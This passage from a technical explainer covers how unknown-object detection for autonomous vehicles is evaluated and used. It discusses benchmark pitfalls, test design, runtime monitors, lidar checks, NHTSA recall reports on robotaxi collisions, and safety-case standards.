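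Wu and colleagues also recommend a second evaluation that leaves out known objects that look unusual, such as oddly shaped birds. On Pascal VOC with OpenImages, removing these objects lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours on a YOLO detector from 53.76% to 44.67%, while that of energy stayed at 93%. This comparison favours distance-based scores, because they used a distance to decide which objects were unusual. A vehicle also has to recognise unusual trucks, so a builder should rely on the result that includes unusual known objects.

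The task remains hard on cleaner images. Wu and colleagues built two new sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with less similar objects. They tested several scores on a BDD100K YOLO detector that they had trained to draw fewer boxes on unknown objects. Nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 70% on the similar objects and 67% on the less similar ones, compared with 87% and 81% for MSP. This ranking agrees with the larger table, but the detector drew only 133 and 85 boxes on the two sets, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

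### Near, far and farther objects

The benchmark also leaves out every unknown object that the detector draws no box around. With BDD100K as known data, the ordinary Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages images, so its published scores cover only the other 41%. The detector trained with VOS drew no box in 54%. The scores of the two detectors therefore come from partly different images, even when a table lists them side by side.

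Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark to count these misses. They removed images with known objects and used the labelled boxes of the unknown ones. The system then either flags each unknown object as unknown, accepts it as a known class, or ignores it. Montoya and colleagues call the share accepted as known the normalised open-set error.

They also sorted the unknown objects by how much they resemble the known classes. With Pascal VOC as known data, "near" objects include zebras, which resemble horses, and laptops, which resemble televisions. Other unknown classes are "far". The sets for BDD100K are "farther", because general photographs resemble driving scenes even less, according to a comparison of CLIP embeddings.

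On average, the methods found and flagged about 14% of the near objects. In the farther sets, methods that use the class output found about 3%, and methods that use activations found about 9%. The detectors did not detect most of the rest. Near objects were easier to find but also more likely to be classified as known, probably because a detector that has learned to put boxes on horses will also put them on zebras.

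FPR95 does not show this pattern. For the energy score on Faster R-CNN, it was 45.5% on near objects and 56.2% on far objects from MS-COCO, but 57.9% on near objects and 52.6% on far objects from OpenImages.

The drop in recall on farther objects may reflect the detector as much as the objects, because the farther results come from detectors trained on BDD100K, while the near and far results come from detectors trained on Pascal VOC. Many of the objects, such as food and tableware, are also irrelevant to driving. Missing labels also lower the measured precision, since a correct alarm on an unlabelled object counts as false.

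### When the photographs give the answer away

Known and unknown boxes in the usual benchmark come from different collections of photographs, so a method can score well by telling the collections apart, as SAFE seems to. Even a trivial cue, whether a box touches the image border, alone gave an AUROC of about 65% for the Deformable DETR that Lee and colleagues tested on BDD100K.

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, trained detectors on Pascal VOC. They took both the known and the unknown test objects from MS-COCO, so that the two groups would not come from different collections.

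| Method | FPR95, known from Pascal VOC (%) | FPR95, known from MS-COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.32 | 81.62 |
| Energy score | 64.30 | 70.14 |
| VOS | 49.11 | 81.70 |

VOS went from leading the energy score by 15 points to trailing it by more than 11. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic examples doesn't carry over to a test where only the object classes differ.

Lee and colleagues' version of this test, in which SAFE scored close to chance, contradicts this. VOS's AUROC changed by only 0.1 points there, but fell by 13 in Caldarella and colleagues' test. One difference is that Lee and colleagues counted only known boxes that matched a labelled object of the predicted class, which excludes the detector's mistakes. If VOS tends to flag mistaken boxes, and the detector makes more mistakes on MS-COCO, that would explain much of the disagreement. VOS's advantage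 is therefore fragile, but the photographs may not be the only cause.

Lee and colleagues tested for such cues directly, using empty boxes. The table shows how many percentage points each score's AUROC on these boxes was from 50%, the value expected of a score that depends only on the object.

| Score | BDD100K, MS-COCO / OpenImages | Pascal VOC, MS-COCO / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.4 / 5.1 | 2.2 / 0.3 |
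| Energy score | 13.7 / 15.4 | 5.2 / 0.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.4 / 26.7 | 4.4 / 17.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7.9 / 4.2 | 8.6 / 0.0 |
| SAFE | 43.3 / 43.5 | 20.7 / 39.3 |
| VOS | 12.8 / 13.1 | 8.9 / 0.8 |
| PLUM | 3.7 / 5.9 | 5.3 / 23.5 |

On empty boxes, PLUM's AUROC stays close to 50% with BDD100K, which makes its results there more credible than SAFE's, although the two methods have nearly the same FPR95. But with Pascal VOC and OpenImages, PLUM's AUROC on empty boxes is 73.5%, so its 94.5% on objects there is probably partly due to the kind of photograph.

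The test can mislead because a box counts as empty if the *detector* found nothing there, and detectors miss most unknown objects. In the camel photograph, an "empty" box could land on a camel, and a score that reacted to it would be correct. A large departure from 50% is therefore a reason to inspect the boxes. It can't simply be subtracted from the published AUROC either, because a score may use the object and the background together.

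### A test for a driving system

The test footage should come from the vehicle's own camera, on the kinds of road where it will drive, with known and unknown objects in the same scenes. An unknown object such as a deer then appears with the same lighting, tarmac and image compression as the known cars around it.

Real hazards are too rare to fill a test set, so a team will have to place crates, tyres and dummy animals on a closed road. If unknown objects appear only there, the road itself can become a cue, so the team should also film it in the same weather with ordinary traffic and with nothing on it.

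Someone then has to label every object on or near the roadway, including those the detector missed, and record its distance. Wu and colleagues publish a tool that uses an open-vocabulary detector to speed up the search for known objects in images that should contain none, but people should still check the result. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without inspecting the images by hand, because a program that could do it would already have solved the detection problem being tested.

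The team should also decide how to label unclear cases before seeing any results. For example, a plastic bag, a tyre mark or a statue on the pavement may not call for an alarm. The team can leave regions that remain ambiguous out of the count, as in OoDIS.

The team should set the confidence and alarm thresholds on footage that is separate from the test footage. If the two come from the same drive, they will show the same parked cars. If they contain the same unknown objects, the test can't show how the system handles new ones.

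At several distances from each unknown object, the test should record whether the system flagged it, accepted it as known or ignored it. The next table gives invented results for a vehicle approaching 100 obstacles.

| Distance | Flagged as unknown | Accepted as known | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| 20–50 m | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 50–100 m | 20 | 10 | 70 |

The system accepted 31 of the 201 boxes on obstacles as known. If its threshold accepts 95% of known boxes, its FPR95 is 15%, close to the best results in the BDD100K comparison. Yet it reports only a fifth of the obstacles at 50 to 100 metres, and a vehicle at 30 metres per second covers 50 metres in 1.7 seconds. A second table by object size would show whether the system misses distant obstacles because they are small or for another reason, such as poor light.

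Measuring recall requires many different objects, because 50 frames of the same crate are not 50 independent tests. If the system finds 18 of 20 objects, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to 85% to 94%. A team that wants to report recall separately for night, rain and each distance needs enough objects in every group.

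Measuring false alarms requires hours of footage of ordinary driving, without staged objects. The team should run the complete system, including any rule that waits for several frames, and count a continuous alarm on one object as a single alarm. A person then has to review the alarms, since some will have been triggered by real unknown objects.

The BDD100K validation set is too small for this. At 10 frames per second, its 10,000 images correspond to less than 17 minutes of driving. They also come from separate moments, so they can't show whether an alarm persists.

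The length of the recording limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can establish. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT), which is about 5% when λT is 3. Three hours without a false alarm therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one per hour. Showing that it is at most one per 100 hours takes 300 hours without a false alarm. In practice, false alarms cluster, for example on one wet night, so the recording should cover many drives and conditions.

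The footage can also be used to improve the system. Caldarella and colleagues trained a small network on a detector's feature vectors, with each box labeled only as known or unknown. Over five rounds of new labels, FPR95 on unknown classes left out of the network's training data fell from 40.38% to 25.00%, without any change to the detector. A team that does this must keep some drives and some classes of unknown object out of training so that it can test on them.

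To compare methods, the team should run each one on the same detector and footage, with the energy score and nearest neighbours as baselines. It should then adjust every method to give the same number of false alarms per hour and compare how many obstacles each one detects while the vehicle still has room to stop.

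## Using the alarm in a vehicle

An alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle responds to it in time. The vehicle can slow down, steer round the object, check another sensor, hand control to a person or stop. It can also save the clip for labelling. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response, so a builder should give each response its own threshold.

Saving a clip doesn't affect traffic, so the threshold for saving one can be loose. To catch objects that the alarm misses, the team should also save clips in which the driver braked or lidar detected an obstacle but the camera alarm didn't go off.

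*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes Level 3 systems, which can ask the driver to take over, from Level 4 systems, which must bring themselves to a safe state. If a driver needs 5 seconds to take over, a vehicle at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. A handover therefore suits a lasting problem such as fog better than a crate 60 metres ahead.

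An emergency can call for several responses in a row. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi entered a fire scene hidden by smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which the manufacturer filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

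### Distance, position and size

The next table gives the distance needed for three manoeuvres, measured from the moment the system first flags the object. The figures are for a dry road and include half a second to confirm the alarm and start the manoeuvre. Gentle braking is 3 m/s², hard braking is 8 m/s², and steering moves the vehicle 2 metres sideways at 3 m/s².

| Speed | Gentle braking to a stop | Hard braking to a stop | Steering round |
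|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 22 m | 11 m | 21 m |
| 20 m/s | 77 m | 35 m | 43 m |
| 30 m/s | 165 m | 71 m | 64 m |

At 30 m/s, steering around an object takes less distance than braking hard, provided the next lane is free. If the alarm comes at 65 metres and the vehicle can only brake, it hits the object at 10 m/s. Slowing to 20 m/s beforehand would halve the distance needed for hard braking. An uncertain alarm about a distant object is therefore a good reason to slow gently and collect more frames.

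Waymo, another robotaxi company, adopted this kind of response after seven of its vehicles drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in May 2026. With its new software, a vehicle slows down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But slowing isn't always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo vehicles that could slow down without stopping after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

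Position matters as much as distance. The vehicle needs to respond to a crate in its path but not to one behind a guard rail. A deer at the roadside is harder to judge because it may jump into the road. Even a wrong label can be useful here. If the detector labels the deer a pedestrian, the object is probably upright and able to move, so the planning software should allow for movement.

A camera can estimate how far away an object is without knowing what it is. On a flat road,

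distance = camera height × focal length / pixels from the horizon down to the bottom of the box

With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object whose box ends 30 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away. If the box is 20 pixels wide, the object is about 1 metre wide, which is too large to drive over.

The formula fails for objects that don't touch the road. A chain hanging 0.7 metres above the road, 20 metres ahead, appears to be 37.5 metres away. Hard braking from 15 m/s takes 22 metres, so the vehicle would seem to have room to stop when it doesn't.

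### What needless braking costs

Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA analysed hard braking by Zoox's vehicles and concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, and three caused injuries. The investigation covered a fleet of only 258 vehicles. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have braked unnecessarily hard, and changed the software.

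NHTSA also examined 7,632 hard-braking events by vehicles from Cruise, a third robotaxi company, and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. The 7,632 events include justified braking. If each crash followed one of these events, about one event in 760 ended in a crash.

Unexpected braking does not always cause a crash. NHTSA counted about 25,900 Tesla cars with reports of unexpected braking but no crashes, and closed that investigation without action by the manufacturer. The risk of a crash evidently depends on how hard a vehicle brakes and what is behind it.

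None of these files lists an unknown-object alarm as a cause of the braking. Cruise, for example, attributed some of it to wrong predictions about road users following closely. But a false alarm that causes the same braking is just as dangerous, so hard braking should require much stronger evidence than slowing down.

### Monitors that judge the whole frame

An alarm that relies on the detector's boxes cannot warn about an object the detector has not boxed. A separate monitor can estimate whether the detector is working badly in the current frame. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that this differs from checking whether the input is unfamiliar. A model can work well in an unfamiliar scene and still fail in a familiar one.

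Yatbaz and colleagues call such monitoring introspection. Their version learns from the detector's own mistakes.

1. It runs the trained detector on labelled images that were not in the detector's training set.
2. It computes mAP for each frame and labels the frame "error" if mAP is below 0.5.
3. It takes the activations of the last backbone layer and sets the smallest ones to zero, as in ASH-P. For BDD100K, it removes the lowest 75%.
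4. A small convolutional network learns to predict the "error" label from the remaining activations.

Only the last two steps run in the vehicle, and the small network predicts the label without needing the correct boxes. The next table compares this method on BDD100K with two alternatives. One uses the activations without pruning, and the other reduces each channel to its mean, maximum and standard deviation.

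| Detector | Error frames missed: pruned / unpruned / statistics (%) | AUROC: pruned / unpruned / statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10.7 / 24.4 / 19.8 | 81.0 / 77.9 / 83.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.8 / 24.1 / 35.0 | 76.8 / 76.2 / 82.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 32.6 / 23.2 / 32.1 | 81.8 / 81.4 / 76.9 |

The method misses only 10.7% of error frames, but it probably raises many false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues report an F1 score of 73.9% for this case, averaged over the "error" and "no error" classes. If the two classes are equally common, that score implies false alarms on about 40% of the frames without errors. A vehicle could drive more cautiously in response to such a signal, but it could hardly stop at every alarm.

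The 10.7% miss rate is also the best result from five pruning levels. The other four missed between 23% and 35% of the error frames, so the pruning level needs careful tuning.

The monitor works poorly on cameras and roads that differ from those in its training data. After training on BDD100K, the FCOS version had an AUROC of 47% on KITTI. The version with simple statistics reached 61%, and its features take 8 milliseconds per frame to prepare, compared with 75 for the pruned activations. The simple-statistics version is therefore the more practical starting point for a builder whose camera differs from the one used for the training data.

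The "error" label can miss two kinds of failure. Because mAP averages over classes, a frame can count as good even though the detector missed a cyclist in a dangerous place, and Yatbaz and colleagues show an example. The label also covers only known objects. If the detector finds every car and pedestrian but misses a deer, the frame counts as good, and the monitor learns not to raise an alarm on such frames.

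*Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) found that in detectors that work on 3D point clouds, earlier layers predict errors better but need more computation. *TRIM* (2026) also monitors 3D detectors through their activations and accounts for changes over time.

### Predicting missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) replaces mAP with a stricter label that marks an image as unsafe if the detector misses even one person. The label ignores all other classes.

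The monitor compares the detector, YOLOv8, with DINO, a general-purpose pretrained vision model. One small network combines YOLOv8's features at three scales with DINO's features and reduces them to a vector of 64 numbers. A second small network reduces DINO's features alone to another 64. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the vectors point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones, so a low score raises the alarm.

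YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in general photographs from MS-COCO. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. The monitor only picks out images in which YOLOv8 is likely to have missed someone; it doesn't find the people YOLOv8 missed. It had an AUROC of 92.9% at this task, compared with 54.3% for nearest neighbours on YOLOv8's features. This supports Dario and colleagues' point that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to failure.

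The gain was smaller in unusual conditions. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts these results.

This monitor isn't ready for use in a vehicle because Zimmermann and colleagues tested it on photographs instead of driving footage, didn't measure its delay, and trained it only on people. It would also raise more alarms than the 5% suggests, since that figure counts only false alarms. In a crowded street, the detector may miss someone in most frames, and the alarm would then be on most of the time. A builder with labelled images of crates and tyres from a test track could add them to the objects that the detector must not miss, which would turn the method into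 a monitor for ignored obstacles.

### Checking the alarm with lidar

Lidar is useful for checking a camera alarm because it works in the dark and detects objects whether or not the system has a class for them. It measures distance with laser pulses, which bounce off a crate as they would off any known object. But the software that interprets the lidar points usually has a fixed class list too. For example, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show a network that labelled an armchair on the road as "road".

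The method makes artificial obstacles by raising patches of road surface in the point cloud with smooth random noise, and trains the network to give these points a high anomaly score. A learned weight then adjusts each score according to the pattern of the logits, because "road" and "building" have far more training points than "bicycle".

Li and colleagues tested the method on STU, a set of lidar recordings with real and deliberately placed road hazards. Average precision over points rose to 61.31%, from 5.17% for the best earlier method. The method did less well on whole objects, finding 25.58% of them, slightly fewer than the 26.14% found by a simple score based on the highest logit. But the published recall and F1 figures imply that about 40% of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 1% for the simple score.

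Recall was 50.50% on the validation recordings, almost twice as high as on the test recordings, so a team that relied on the validation results would have greatly overestimated the alarm's recall.

Another method, *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026), compares the lidar features of each box with text descriptions of the known classes. Its FPR95 was 37% to 39% on nuScenes, a driving dataset with lidar. Like the camera scores, it applies only to boxes that the detector has already drawn.

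Requiring both sensors to raise an alarm would remove many false alarms but also many correct ones. If the camera flags 76% of obstacles and lidar flags 26%, with independent errors, both would flag only about 20%. It makes more sense for the vehicle to slow down when either sensor raises an alarm and brake hard only when both do.

The lidar check can also be done without a trained network, by searching inside the camera's box for points that rise above the road. This works without needing to classify the object, but it works poorly for low, distant objects. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them at 60 metres is about 21 centimetres, so a plank 10 centimetres high can lie between two beams.

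### Collisions with chains and a pole

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's robotaxis after reports of incidents that included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the resulting files whether the robotaxis failed to detect an object or detected it and failed to respond properly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or responded to them, and entered "not reported" as the cause, so the report doesn't establish whether the system ignored the barriers, misjudged their distance or detected them correctly and drove on. The collisions happened even though Waymo's vehicles have lidar and radar as well as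 cameras.

Waymo states that new software made such collisions much less likely, but doesn't give collision rates from before and after the update. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still installing the update, and the file doesn't list that vehicle's software version.

The other case is a wooden utility pole that an empty Waymo vehicle hit at low speed in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

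- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates the harm from hitting the object. The system therefore seems to have detected the pole but misjudged it. An "unknown" flag would have helped only if the planning software had treated unknown objects as damaging to hit. Waymo again reported no cause, but it changed the software and the map.

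NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The files contain no evidence on whether any of the unknown-object methods would have prevented these collisions.

### What a safety case must show

A developer normally has to argue that a driving system is safe enough before putting it on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the usual form of this argument, the safety case, which combines documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. A safety case holds only for a stated operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for.

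An object can be outside the detector's class list and still inside this domain. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it, even if such signs hardly appear in the training data. Similarly, a developer whose domain includes country roads has to account for deer.

The safety case then needs requirements for each component. In daylight, for example, the alarm might have to flag 95% of objects taller than 20 centimetres in the vehicle's lane at least 80 metres ahead. Testers independent of the developers should check whether the system meets this requirement. Hodge and colleagues also call for a plan for handling alerts in operation, covering the immediate action, an assessment of the impact and the steps to fix the problem.

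Three standards are relevant to unknown hazards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a detector that works as designed misses a mattress. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires the developer to argue that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, with a process for detecting and learning from unexpected events in operation. None sets a required FPR95 or AUROC.

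A benchmark score doesn't show how often a vehicle will crash. A rough estimate needs five other numbers:

collisions = (obstacles met × share missed until too late × share of misses that end in a collision) + (false hard braking × share that ends in a collision)

The values in the next table are invented, except for the one crash in 760 hard-braking events, which comes from the Cruise file. In this example, the vehicle meets 100 obstacles per million kilometres, and half of the late misses end in a collision.

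| Alarm threshold | Missed until too late | False hard braking per million km | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions from braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Loose | 5% | 10,000 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 15.7 |

The loose threshold halves the misses but more than doubles the collisions. This trade-off would change if the vehicle only slowed gently for doubtful alarms, or if collisions with obstacles were much more severe than rear-end collisions.

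FPR95 does not measure any of these quantities. Fleet recordings can show how often vehicles meet obstacles, closed-road tests can measure how many the system fails to detect in time, and long drives in ordinary traffic can count false braking. Simulation can help estimate how often a miss or false braking leads to a collision. After release, the vehicle should log when it first detected each obstacle, what score it gave and what it did next, so that the developer can distinguish obstacles the vehicle missed from those it detected but still hit.
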